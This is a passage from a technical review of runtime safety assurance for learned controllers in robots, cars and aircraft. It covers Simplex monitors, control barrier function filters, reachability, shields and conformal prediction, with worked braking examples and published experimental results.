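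A latched monitor leaves the backup in control until a separate release condition holds. Phan and colleagues report that in the original Simplex designs, a controller that had proposed an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it by hand. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system instead releases control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

Monitors commonly use a stricter threshold for returning control than for switching to the backup, which is known as hysteresis. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At that speed, their monitor switches if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, but returns control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover can travel at most the difference, 0.4 metres, in five time steps, so the monitor will not have to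 switch again immediately.

The monitor can also simulate the learned controller from the current state and return control only if it would not soon have to intervene again. In Musau and colleagues' system, the learned controller regains control only after proposing safe commands for 30 control periods in a row, or 1.5 seconds. The safety argument is the same under all of these rules because the monitor still checks every command after control returns. The choice of rule does affect how long the machine relies on the backup, which usually performs worse.

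### Retraining after an intervention

Switching to the backup does not correct the learned controller, which may output the same dangerous command again. The Neural Simplex architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the controller's neural network while the backup is in control. The network still outputs commands, but the machine does not carry them out. A simulation predicts the result of each command, and the training algorithm heavily penalises any that are unrecoverable.

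Phan and colleagues tested this on the simulated rover, which had to reach a target in a field of 12 obstacles. The monitor switched to the backup controller in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers then tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting points. After retraining, the runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and those in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the gain might be smaller in an unfamiliar field.

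The penalty was essential. In another experiment, with a pendulum, the researchers replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's safe one and trained the network on the replacement. These networks proposed an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs, because training on corrected commands gave them no information about their own mistakes. Networks trained with the penalty never proposed one.

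Retraining gives the monitor fewer dangerous commands to catch, but engineers have to measure the controller's failure rate again afterwards.

### Backups that nobody has verified

Standard Simplex needs proof that the backup is safe, which is hard to obtain if the backup is itself a neural network or a complex optimisation program. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by always keeping a checked plan in memory. In each control period:

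1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and is meant to end in a permanently safe condition, such as standing still.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check does not finish in time, the monitor keeps the stored plan.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan.

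The proof is again by induction. The machine starts with a permanently safe plan. After it carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe, and the monitor accepts a replacement only after showing that it is permanently safe too. The machine therefore always has a safe plan in memory, even if both controllers are wrong at once. A second theorem, on performance, shows that the learned controller stays in control throughout if it proposes only recoverable commands, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

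In one test, simulated F-16s started on a circle and flew towards its centre, where they would have collided. The backup was an early neural network version of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had mainly considered two aircraft at a time, and Mehmood and colleagues adapted it to larger groups. The monitor required the aircraft to stay 1,500 feet apart, well above the 500 feet that defines a near collision.

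With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone, while Black-Box Simplex kept them all at least 1,602 feet apart. With four, both methods were safe. The minimum separation was 5,342 feet for the networks alone and 1,600 feet for Black-Box Simplex, which needed much smaller detours. With 15, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

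That last margin of half a foot was possible because the monitor's model matched the simulated aircraft. On a real aircraft, the monitor would have to allow for wind and measurement errors. Computing time could also be a limit. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating 15 aircraft one after another to check a 30-second plan would take about 8 seconds, but the controllers choose a new command every 2 seconds. The aircraft would stay safe by following their stored plans, but might make little progress towards their destinations.

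### Real-time reachability on a model racing car

Musau and colleagues built a monitor for the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car that researchers use to test driving software. Twenty times a second, the monitor computes a region containing every position the car could reach in the next second if the main controller's current command stayed the same. It assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction. If this region touches a wall, an obstacle or another car's predicted path, the backup controller takes over.

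The monitor has 25 milliseconds for this calculation. It starts with a coarse enclosure, then repeats the calculation while time remains, halving the time step each time, so that it rejects fewer safe commands. On the car's own computer, it missed fewer than 2% of its deadlines on average.

The researchers compared three main controllers in simulation. One was a neural network that steered from camera images and had learned by imitating a path-following program. The others were conventional: a path follower and a "gap follower", which steers towards the largest open space. Each drove five one-minute runs in 12 combinations of speed, number of cars and obstacles. Adding up the collision rates that Musau and colleagues report gives these totals:

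| Main controller | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The gap follower performed worse with Simplex. All ten collisions with Simplex happened at the lowest speed with two cars on the track, where the gap follower alone had none. The backup was an unverified, more cautious version of the same gap follower. It drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stopped when an obstacle was within half a metre. The other car was moving at 0.5 metres per second, so it may have run into the slower car.

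The design also leaves a gap in the safety argument. The monitor checks whether the main controller's command is safe for one second, but not whether the backup could still prevent a collision after that. The car can therefore pass the check and still enter a state in which a collision is unavoidable. Musau and colleagues acknowledge this. In later experiments they eliminated all collisions by predicting much further ahead, but the backup then had to drive far more of the time.

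Uncertainty about the model of the car also reduced how often the neural network was in control. With exact values for the car's acceleration and motor characteristics, the network was in control about 80% of the time. This fell to 45% when the monitor allowed for errors of 30% in these values. When the monitor allowed for errors of 45% and the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors, the network was in control only 1.6% of the time.

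### A backup that is safe only under the wrong model

Jäger and colleagues measured what can happen when a monitor relies on an inaccurate model. They derived their safe sets from a simple model of the robot's motion that left out wheel slip and motor delays. They first simulated the robot with this model and reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each run. Predicting one control period ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre of its path in all 4,000 runs.

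On the real robot, the same monitor let it stray more than 11 metres. Predicting further ahead made the monitor switch earlier and compensated for the errors in the model:

| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Largest distance from the path on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 metres |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.31 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.11 metres |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.68 metres |

The researchers found by trial that 0.75 seconds was adequate, so the 1-metre limit on the real robot is based on measurement rather than proof. At that setting, the backup controller made 70 takeovers without a violation. By the 3/*n* rule, the probability of a violation is below about 4% per takeover if future takeovers resemble those in the test.

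Jäger and colleagues then tested a neural network trained on recordings of a person driving the robot. In three runs on an urban track, with predictions 0.6 seconds ahead, the backup took over about once per run for roughly a second. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

In the car example, a wet road that halved the braking would have a similar effect. A monitor that still assumed 5 m/s² would switch at 49.8 metres instead of the 93.5 metres needed, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second.

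### No safe place to stop, and conflicting hazards

A car's backup set normally consists of states in which the car is stopped. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circular holding pattern away from other traffic and terrain. This pattern does not keep the aeroplane safe indefinitely, because it must land before its fuel runs out. A spacecraft near another one can use an orbit that keeps it at a safe distance without thrust.

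Stopping can also be dangerous for a car, for example on a railway crossing or in a fast lane. Even pulling over to stop safely can do harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi did so in San Francisco in 2023 with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

A vehicle can be in the safe set for each of several hazards separately and still have no manoeuvre that avoids them all. For example, a car may be able to avoid an obstacle ahead by braking and a truck behind by accelerating, but it cannot do both at once. The safety argument therefore needs one safe set that covers all the hazards together.

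Hobbs and colleagues describe two designs for aircraft. In a modular design, each hazard has its own monitor and backup, and the decision logic deals with the most urgent hazard first, as a human pilot would. Engineers can verify and replace each part separately, but the aircraft may avoid the ground by flying into forbidden airspace. In an integrated design, the system for avoiding other aircraft rejects any manoeuvre that would lead into the ground. This produces better choices but greatly increases cost and development time.

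### Commands that are safe but prevent the mission

A command that causes no collision can still make a vehicle skip a required stop, enter a restricted area or run out of fuel before reaching its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the monitor to detect such commands. The extended monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if any predicted state breaks a driving-safety limit or makes the rest of the mission impossible.

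Tsai and Hariri inserted faulty mission commands into a driving simulator and ran each method 108 times. The vehicle completed 44% of missions with no monitor. An ordinary Simplex monitor detected none of the mission faults and did not improve the success rate, while the extended monitor raised it to 73%. In another test, with 36 runs per method, a learned driving policy issued the commands, and the extended monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

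Predicting one step ahead gave a success rate of 52%, compared with 72% for four steps, and longer predictions added almost nothing. In runs without faults, the monitor also unnecessarily rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted.

The extended monitor failed in 30 runs. The backup had taken over in all of them, and in 24 both driving safety and the mission failed. Detection was late or missing in nine runs. The backup only slowed the vehicle and kept it in its lane, which was often not enough in dense traffic, so preventing most of these failures would require a more capable backup.

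In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) argue that existing methods for designing backups have a similar weakness, because they guarantee that the machine will recover eventually but set no deadline and cover only a small region. Their method takes a recovery deadline as an input and, among the backups that meet it, searches for the one with the largest safe set. Its guarantees also depend on how well its linear approximation of the machine's motion matches the real machine.

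## Filters that correct unsafe commands

A safety filter changes an unsafe command from the learned controller only as much as needed to make it safe, whereas a backup controller replaces the whole command. At every control step, the filter solves an optimisation problem to find the command closest to the learned controller's that keeps the machine in the safe set. A command that is already safe passes through unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering. An invariant set is one that the machine never leaves once it is inside.

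### The barrier condition

To judge a single command, the filter uses a barrier function *h*, which is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The machine stays in the set if *h* never falls while it is at zero. A test that applied only there would be useless in practice, because the boundary has no thickness and a computer that checks at intervals would step over it. Engineers therefore impose a condition that holds throughout the safe set:

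rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. If *α* is 0.5 per second, *h* may fall at a rate of at most half its current value per second. Starting from *h*₀, it can then never be lower than *h*₀e^(−*αt*) after *t* seconds. A value of 20 may drop to 12.1 after one second and 7.4 after two, but it cannot reach zero. At the boundary the permitted rate of fall is zero, so the machine can approach the edge of the safe set but cannot cross it. Other increasing functions of *h* that are zero at zero can replace *αh*, though many designs, including the one in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), use the simple multiple.

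### The braking car with a filter

Consider again the car that can brake at 5 m/s². The function that described its explicit safe set can also serve as its barrier function:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/10,

which is the distance that would be left over after a full stop. Let *u* be the commanded acceleration, negative for braking. The distance *d* shrinks by *v* metres every second, and the stopping distance changes by *vu*/5, so

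rate of change of *h* = −*v* − *vu*/5.

Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for *u* gives

*u* ≤ 5(*αh*/*v* − 1).

At 20 metres per second and 60 metres from the obstacle, *h* is 60 − 40 = 20. With *α* = 0.5, the limit is 5(0.5 × 20/20 − 1) = −2.5 m/s². If the learned controller requests an acceleration of +1 m/s², the filter instead commands braking at 2.5 m/s², the closest permitted value. At the edge of the safe set, where *h* = 0, the limit is −5 m/s², or full braking. The condition therefore never requires more braking than the car can deliver if the car starts in the safe set.

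The choice of *α* decides how early the filter acts and how hard the car has to brake later. Suppose that the car approaches at 20 metres per second and the learned controller never requests any braking:

| *α* (per second) | Distance at which the filter first acts | Braking one second later | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 m | 1.8 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |
| 1 | 60 m | 3.0 m/s² | 4.7 m/s² |
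| 2 | 50 m | 4.2 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |

A small *α* gives a smoother ride but rules out a lot of safe driving, since the car could still stop from 40 metres. A large *α* lets the learned controller act without correction for longer and makes the filter behave more like a monitor that switches to full braking at the last moment. A large *α* can also break the safety guarantee, which assumes that the filter acts continuously. With *α* = 20 and 1 metre to spare, the condition lets the car continue at 20 metres per second. If the next check comes a tenth of a second later, the car will be 1 metre outside the safe set.

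With only one command to adjust, the filter cuts the request off at the limit. A vehicle that can both brake and steer has many safe combinations, so the filter chooses the one with the smallest squared distance from the request. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. To define the distance, the engineer must decide how much braking counts as equal to a degree of steering.

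### When no command satisfies the condition

Hobbs and colleagues set two requirements for such a filter. Any command that satisfies the barrier condition must keep the machine in a set of states that contains no violations, and every state in that set must have at least one command within the actuators' limits that satisfies the condition. The left-over stopping distance meets both requirements. The more obvious choice, *h* = *d*, does not work because its rate of change is −*v*, which does not contain *u*. Braking affects the distance only later, by changing the speed, so no command can affect the condition.

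Engineers address this with high-order barrier functions, which apply the condition twice. For the car, they first require the speed to stay below a multiple of the distance, for example *v* ≤ 0.5*d*, and then treat 0.5*d* − *v* as a new barrier function. With *α* = 0.5 again, the limit becomes *u* ≤ 0.25*d* − *v*. At 60 metres and 20 metres per second, this is −5 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver. At 50 metres and the same speed, it is −7.5 m/s², so the optimisation has no solution, even though the car is safe because it needs only 40 metres to stop.

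Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this problem for machines with linear equations of motion, such as this car, in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. Their tests establish in advance whether a permitted command exists at every state in a region. The tests also help the designer choose *α* in the last step and identify conflicts that no value of *α* could remove. Without such a test, the filter needs a fallback for when the optimisation fails. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists a fallback among a filter's basic needs, along with fresh state estimates with justified error bounds. An estimate that is 0.3 seconds old overstates the car's distance by 6 metres, so the filter may compute *h* = 6 when the car is already at the edge of the safe set.

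A filter that always finds a safe command can still keep the machine from doing its job. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses machines whose ordinary controller would always reach its target. With a barrier filter added, they may come to rest somewhere else, circle endlessly or drift away without limit. For example, a robot that drives straight towards a target behind a wide obstacle can stop safely in front of the obstacle and stay stuck there without help, because the filter removes every forward command and the controller never commands a detour.

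### Allowing for disturbances

A slope, a gust or an error in the model can push the machine in a way that the barrier condition leaves out. If engineers know a bound on the push, they can require the condition to hold for every disturbance within it. Suppose a slope can add up to 0.5 m/s² to the car's acceleration. Full braking then guarantees a deceleration of only 4.5 m/s², so the barrier function becomes *d* − *v*²/9 and the limit becomes

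*u* ≤ 4.5(*αh*/*v* − 1) − 0.5.

In the earlier situation, at 60 metres and with *α* = 0.5, the filter now brakes at 3.25 m/s² instead of 2.5. Hobbs and colleagues point out that when several disturbances act at once, the filter often has to check only their extreme combinations, because the condition is linear in the disturbance.

The filter still gives some protection if the designer left the disturbance out. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the machine stays within an enlarged version of the safe set. Suppose the car meets the same slope at the edge of the safe set, travelling at 20 metres per second. With the original barrier function and *α* = 0.5, *h* would fall to about −1.9 metres before recovering, and a larger *α* would reduce this overshoot. But the calculation assumes that the brakes can exceed 5 m/s² when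 the filter requires it. If they cannot, the car can move further and further outside the safe set.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A barrier filter needs a good barrier function, and for most machines nobody can write one down by inspection. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes the largest possible safe set. It assigns each state a value equal to the smallest safety margin the machine will have from then on, under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. States with a value of zero or more make up the safe set.

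The usual method covers the range of states with a grid:

1. Give each grid point its present safety margin, such as the distance to the obstacle.
2. For each point, find the command whose worst possible next state has the highest value.
3. Lower the point's value to that next value if it is smaller than the present margin.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

Because the calculation includes the worst disturbance, the result holds for any disturbance within the assumed bound. The corresponding filter passes every requested command while the system is inside the safe set and applies the best safe command at the boundary. This interferes as little as possible, but the corrections are late and abrupt.

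The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid values per variable, the car's two variables require 10,000 grid points, and six variables require a trillion. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six variables. *Safety with Agency* (2025) uses both reachability and barrier functions in a filter that assists human racing drivers while changing their inputs as little as possible.

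### Predictive safety filters

At every control step, a predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of commands. The first command must be as close as possible to the requested one, and every predicted state must respect the constraints. The last predicted state must also lie in a small set that engineers already know to be safe, such as a state in which the machine is standing still. The machine carries out only the first command, and then the filter plans again. This method avoids computing a large safe set in advance.

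As in Black-Box Simplex, the filter can fall back on the rest of the last valid plan. For the car at 60 metres, a filter that plans in half-second steps would allow the requested acceleration of +1 m/s², because half a second later the car would be 49.9 metres from the obstacle and need 42 metres to stop.

A disturbance can make the rest of the old plan invalid, so engineers tighten the constraints, for example by making the car plan to stop several metres short. The guarantee then holds if the extra margin covers the largest disturbance. Some designs use a margin that covers only most disturbances, which makes safety highly probable but not certain.

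*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) uses autonomous and assisted racing as a test case because many earlier demonstrations involved small or nearly linear systems operating well within their limits. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (2024), Milios, Wabersich and colleagues also require the vehicle to converge to its intended path, since a car can avoid every obstacle and still weave. They demonstrate this on a driver-assistance task.

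Backup-based filters simplify the search further by simulating a single backup manoeuvre, as a monitor with an implicit safe set does. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the filter applies the barrier condition to each point on the simulated path and corrects a request gradually as the path gets closer to a constraint. To do so, it has to calculate how a small change in the present state would shift the whole path, which takes more computing than a simple switch. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such designs by the states in which each leaves the main controller's commands unchanged.

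### Shields for discrete actions

Some decisions are choices from a short list, such as "wait", "overtake" or "turn left", and cannot be corrected by a small adjustment. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shielding for these decisions in 2018. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys the method and the work that followed.

The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A rule may require that two robots never collide, or that one signal follow another within five steps. The designer also supplies a finite model of everything in the surroundings that matters for safety. A program then solves a game in which the environment tries to force a violation. The program marks the states that violate a rule, then repeatedly marks the states from which the environment can force the machine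 into a marked one, until there are no more to mark. The shield allows every action that is certain to avoid the marked states.

For example, a car on a road divided into cells can change its speed by only one cell per step at a time. It is moving at two cells per step and has two free cells before a wall. If it keeps its speed, it ends the step in the last free cell. It can then slow only to one cell per step, so it will hit the wall on the next move. The shield therefore blocks "keep speed" and leaves only "brake".

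A shield can replace an unsafe action after the learned controller chooses it, or remove unsafe actions from the controller's options beforehand. It guarantees safety for every behavior of the environment that its model allows. When the environment is too unpredictable for such a guarantee, a probabilistic shield blocks any action whose probability of staying safe is below a threshold. Researchers have used this technique to enforce 43 safety rules in 31 Atari games, looking a limited number of steps ahead.

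For large models, computing the shield takes a long time and storing it takes a lot of memory. A program can instead analyse only the next few steps during operation, but Könighofer and colleagues note that this version has no upper limit on its computing time. It suits machines that can stop and wait for the answer, which a moving car cannot do. They add that no algorithm can compute the most permissive safe restriction in general for machines with continuous motion, so designers have to simplify the motion or block some safe commands.

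| Filter | What it computes | Guarantee under a bounded disturbance | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A limit on the current command | Stays in the safe set if the condition allows for every disturbance within the bound | Finding a valid barrier function |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | The largest safe set, in advance | Stays in that set against the worst disturbance | More than about six state variables |
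| Predictive filter | A complete plan at every step | Respects the constraints if the plan's margins cover the disturbance | Computing time on board |
| Shield | The allowed actions in each state of a finite model | No violation for any move in the model, or a minimum probability of none | Size of the model |

A disturbance outside the bound, or a move that the designer left out of the game, voids these guarantees.

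### Learned barrier functions

When a machine has too many state variables for a grid, researchers can train a neural network to approximate the barrier function or the reachability value. The resulting filter looks the same from outside, but the network may give a positive value to a state from which a crash is unavoidable. Before such a function counts as a guarantee, somebody has to prove the following for every state in the operating range, since a test on samples is not enough:

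- The function is negative in every state that violates a safety requirement.
- Wherever it is zero or positive, some command within the actuators' limits satisfies the barrier condition.
- That command satisfies the condition for every disturbance within the stated bound.

The function must also be differentiable everywhere, which a ReLU network is not, because its output has kinks. Verification tools can prove such properties for small networks, but the barrier function checks in VNN-COMP 2026 went no higher than six state variables, about the limit of what a grid can handle without learning.

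For larger systems the evidence is experimental. Oh and colleagues trained a filter for a simulated car with more than 40 sensor readings and tested it in two ways. When the filter used only the network's value to judge whether a request was safe, it reduced violations but did not eliminate them, because the network was sometimes wrong. A second version simulated each request followed by the learned backup manoeuvre, and accepted the request only if the car came to a safe stop. This version had no violations in either of two tasks across five training runs each. Its guarantee holds even when the network is wrong, provided the simulation matches the car.

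*FAITH* (2026) reports a measured safety rate of 99.98% for a learned filter in one environment and 100% in another. Even if 99.98% is the true rate, one case in 5,000 is unsafe. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its learned filter allowed more failures when it was trained on data that no longer over-represented them. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a network estimates whether a corrected command is safe, and another learned policy takes over if a short search finds no command that the network rates as safe. None of these components is a trusted backup in the sense of the Simplex architecture.

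### Training a controller with the filter active

Developers can also switch the filter on during training, so that a controller learning by trial and error does not wreck the machine, but the controller may then never learn to be safe by itself. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 controllers in simulation, with and without several kinds of filter, and then tested them with the filter on and off. They trained ten controllers for each combination of settings because the outcome of reinforcement learning depends heavily on chance.

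In one task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to arrive slowly, obeying a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. These are the results for motion in two dimensions, a barrier filter and PPO, a common training algorithm. Each row covers 1,000 test runs with the filter on and 1,000 with it off:

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Average steps per run that broke a limit, filter off |
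|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 61.0% | 37.1% | 126 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 68.3% | 69.2% | 1.2 |
| Filter, no penalty | 95.7% | 23.2% | 127 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 93.3% | 79.7% | 153 |

Controllers trained with the filter and no penalty docked most often while the filter was on and least often after it was removed. They had learned to fly too fast and rely on the filter to slow them down. Penalizing each intervention during training prevented most of the drop in docking rate, but without the filter, those controllers broke a limit in 153 of the 391 steps of an average run. Controllers trained without a filter and penalized for violations docked less often but hardly ever broke a limit.

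The type of safeguard made a large difference. Controllers trained with the same penalty and a monitor that switches to a backup docked in 88% of runs with the monitor and 89% without it, and broke a limit in only about one step per run. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that because a switching monitor intervenes only at the last moment, the controller experiences more of the consequences of its own commands. A barrier filter corrects the controller earlier and more often. The penalty for an intervention was also only 0.001 points, compared with at least 0.1 for a speed violation, and the study did not vary it.

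Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers sometimes became dependent on the safeguard, with results varying from one training run to the next. In the pendulum task, most controllers did equally well with and without it. In the docking task, controllers trained with barrier filters docked successfully earlier in training but then needed more practice to reach a high score. PPO benefited more from training with a safeguard than SAC did. SAC, an algorithm that deliberately favours untried actions, hardly ever learned to dock under any setting. The worst option for PPO was training on the filter's corrected commands as if the controller had chosen them. In the docking test with the barrier filter, controllers trained this way never docked, a failure similar to that of the pendulum networks that Phan and colleagues trained on the backup's commands. A well-designed reward mattered more than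 a filter during training.

Oh and colleagues have since proved that a filter need not reduce performance if it stays on during both training and operation. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every command that would take the machine out of the largest safe set and changes no others. A controller that learns to perform as well as possible behind this filter, and then operates behind it, does as well in the long run as the best controller that never violates a constraint. The theorem also assumes that training starts in safe states and that neither the machine nor its surroundings change. In their experiments with approximate filters, controllers trained with a filter scored as well as or better than those trained without one. On a task that rewarded fast driving close to a wall, the controller with the simulation-based filter learned considerably faster.

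This does not contradict the docking results, because Hamilton and colleagues removed the filter and Oh and colleagues kept it. Several newer experiments also favour using the same filter throughout. In *FAITH*, leaving the filter's effect on the machine out of training lowered the controller's score and made safety slightly worse. *Turning Safety into Competence* describes controllers that learn to avoid unnecessary corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a planner for a drifting car. The filter changed the planner's output heavily at first and less as training went on. In the early runs, the car strayed so far from its path that the run had to end, even with the filter on.

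*Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers that also choose how long to wait before their next command. Longer waits reduce communication. Removing both the safety override and the penalty for triggering it shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds for a quadrotor. The experiment did not remove them separately, so it does not show which of them helped.

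A controller's dependence on its filter is harmless only while the filter is on and working. If a sensor fault or a missed deadline disables the filter, a controller like the ones in the docking test will start violating limits almost immediately, whereas one trained with a penalty for violations might continue safely for a long time. A developer who trains a controller with a filter therefore also has to test it in simulation without the filter, and count violations as well as completed missions.

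## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and perception errors

Every monitor and filter described so far works from an estimate of the machine's state. If that estimate is wrong, even a correct monitor can permit a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary van 45 metres away, and its camera network misses the van and reports only a truck 200 metres ahead. The car needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor's barrier function, the distance left over after a full stop, is calculated as 160 metres instead of 5, so the monitor allows a command to accelerate.

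Nothing in that calculation reveals the mistake. Engineers can add other monitors that check what the calculation depends on:

- A state monitor compares the machine's estimated position and speed with the safe set.
- An input monitor compares sensor data with the data used to train the network that processes them.
- An assumption monitor checks a premise of a safety proof, for example that the brakes can deliver 5 m/s².

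On a wet road at night, glare may trigger the input monitor and weak braking may trigger the assumption monitor, while the state monitor detects nothing unusual.

### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, mention two common scores. One is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The autoencoder usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly because it was trained only on images from the training data. The other score is the distance between the input and representative examples from the training data.

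To set the threshold, a developer can run the detector on familiar images held back from training and choose a value that only 1% of them exceed. At ten images a second, this gives a false alarm every ten seconds on average, which is far too often if each alarm stops the car. A threshold that one familiar image in a million exceeds would give one false alarm in about 28 hours of driving, but it would let more unfamiliar images through. The developer cannot measure the rate of missed detections in the same way, because no set of test images represents all the conditions nobody foresaw.

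An unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. The network may correctly recognise a bus painted in an unusual pattern, even though the image gets a high novelty score. It may also miss a pedestrian in an image that closely resembles its training data. Developers therefore have to measure how often the network is wrong at each score level.

Unfamiliar images can greatly increase a classifier's error rate. Mao and colleagues trained a network to judge from an image whether a simulated racing car was on the track. It classified 0.42% of unsafe states as safe on ordinary images, and 52.78% on 500 images that differed strongly from the training data. Those images came from another network that forecasts future camera views, so they contained visual distortions rather than new kinds of road. The researchers then let the classifier adapt during operation. For each image, it made several altered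 copies, for example rotated or with different contrast, and adjusted its weights to classify them all consistently. This reduced the error on the 500 images to 7.07%. For a small physical car, the error was 2.69% on ordinary images and 18.25% on distorted ones, and adaptation reduced the latter to 9.15%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of past errors into a bound on the next one, without assuming any particular shape for the error distribution. In an invented example, a developer wants a bound on a camera network's distance error that holds 80% of the time:

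1. Drive towards an obstacle nine separate times, in the conditions expected in operation, and record one error from each approach.
2. Sort the errors. Here they are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6 metres.
3. Calculate (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) and round up, where *n* is the number of errors and *α* is the share of cases in which the bound may fail. This gives 10 × 0.8 = 8.
4. Use the eighth smallest error, 1.1 metres, as the bound.

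If the network now reports an obstacle 50 metres away, the monitor assumes 48.9 metres.

The method works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are sorted by size. In eight of those places, it is at most 1.1 metres. This requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of occurrence is equally likely. Errors from separate approaches in the same conditions are exchangeable, but errors from ten consecutive images of one approach are not, because they are nearly the same. Mao and colleagues state that, for this reason, each of their calibration examples comes from an independent run.

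A stricter bound needs more data. For 90%, the developer would have to use the largest of the nine errors, 1.6 metres. For 95%, the formula requires the tenth smallest error, but there are only nine, so the developer needs at least 19 approaches. A bound that fails only once in a million cases needs almost a million approaches.

The 80% is also an average. If the developer repeated the procedure many times with nine new approaches each time, about 7% of the resulting bounds would cover less than 60% of later errors. Coverage can vary between conditions too. If a fifth of all driving takes place in rain, a bound that holds in every dry case and fails in every wet one still reaches 80%. If conditions change, the guarantee no longer applies. In fog, every error might exceed 1.1 metres, and the bound would not change until somebody collected new data.

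### Predicting safety from camera images

Mao and colleagues use conformal prediction to estimate how likely a machine is to be safe at a future time, given only its recent camera images and commands. Their predictors need no equations of motion. In one design, a network compresses each image into 32 numbers, a second network forecasts their future values, and a third classifies the forecast state as safe or unsafe. A simpler design predicts safety directly from the images.

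A network's raw output is often a poor estimate of probability. For one racing-car predictor looking 60 steps ahead, the predicted and observed rates of safety differed by about 7 percentage points on average. Recalibration on separate data reduced the difference to 0.8 points. To bound the remaining error, the researchers sort predictions into bins of similar values and draw many random samples from each bin. For each sample, they compare the average prediction with the share of cases that were safe, then apply the conformal rank rule to the differences. With *α* = 0.05, the average bound was 9 percentage points for the racing car, 4 for a simulated pole-balancing task and 6 for the small physical car. On test data, the bounds held 96% to 99% of the time.

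The guarantee covers only the average of each bin, so a bin with an average of 90% could contain some situations with an 80% chance of staying safe and others with a 100% chance. An uncertainty of several percentage points may be acceptable for deciding when to slow down, but it is far too large for checking a target of one failure in a million. Predictions also get less accurate further into the future. In yes-or-no predictions for the racing car, the eight predictor designs classified 17% to 29% of unsafe outcomes as safe at 60 steps ahead, and 34% to 54% at 180 steps.

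Mao and colleagues expect a very unfamiliar run to produce less certain predictions and wider intervals, which would serve as a warning. Their theorem does not guarantee this, because the interval widths come from the calibration data.

The choice of time span matters as well. If random disturbances can always push a machine out of its safe set eventually, its probability of staying safe forever is zero in every state, so this number cannot show which states are safer. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, use the rate of decline instead. After a large number of steps *t*, the probability that the machine has stayed safe is approximately

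*c* × *φ*(*x*) × *γ*ᵗ,

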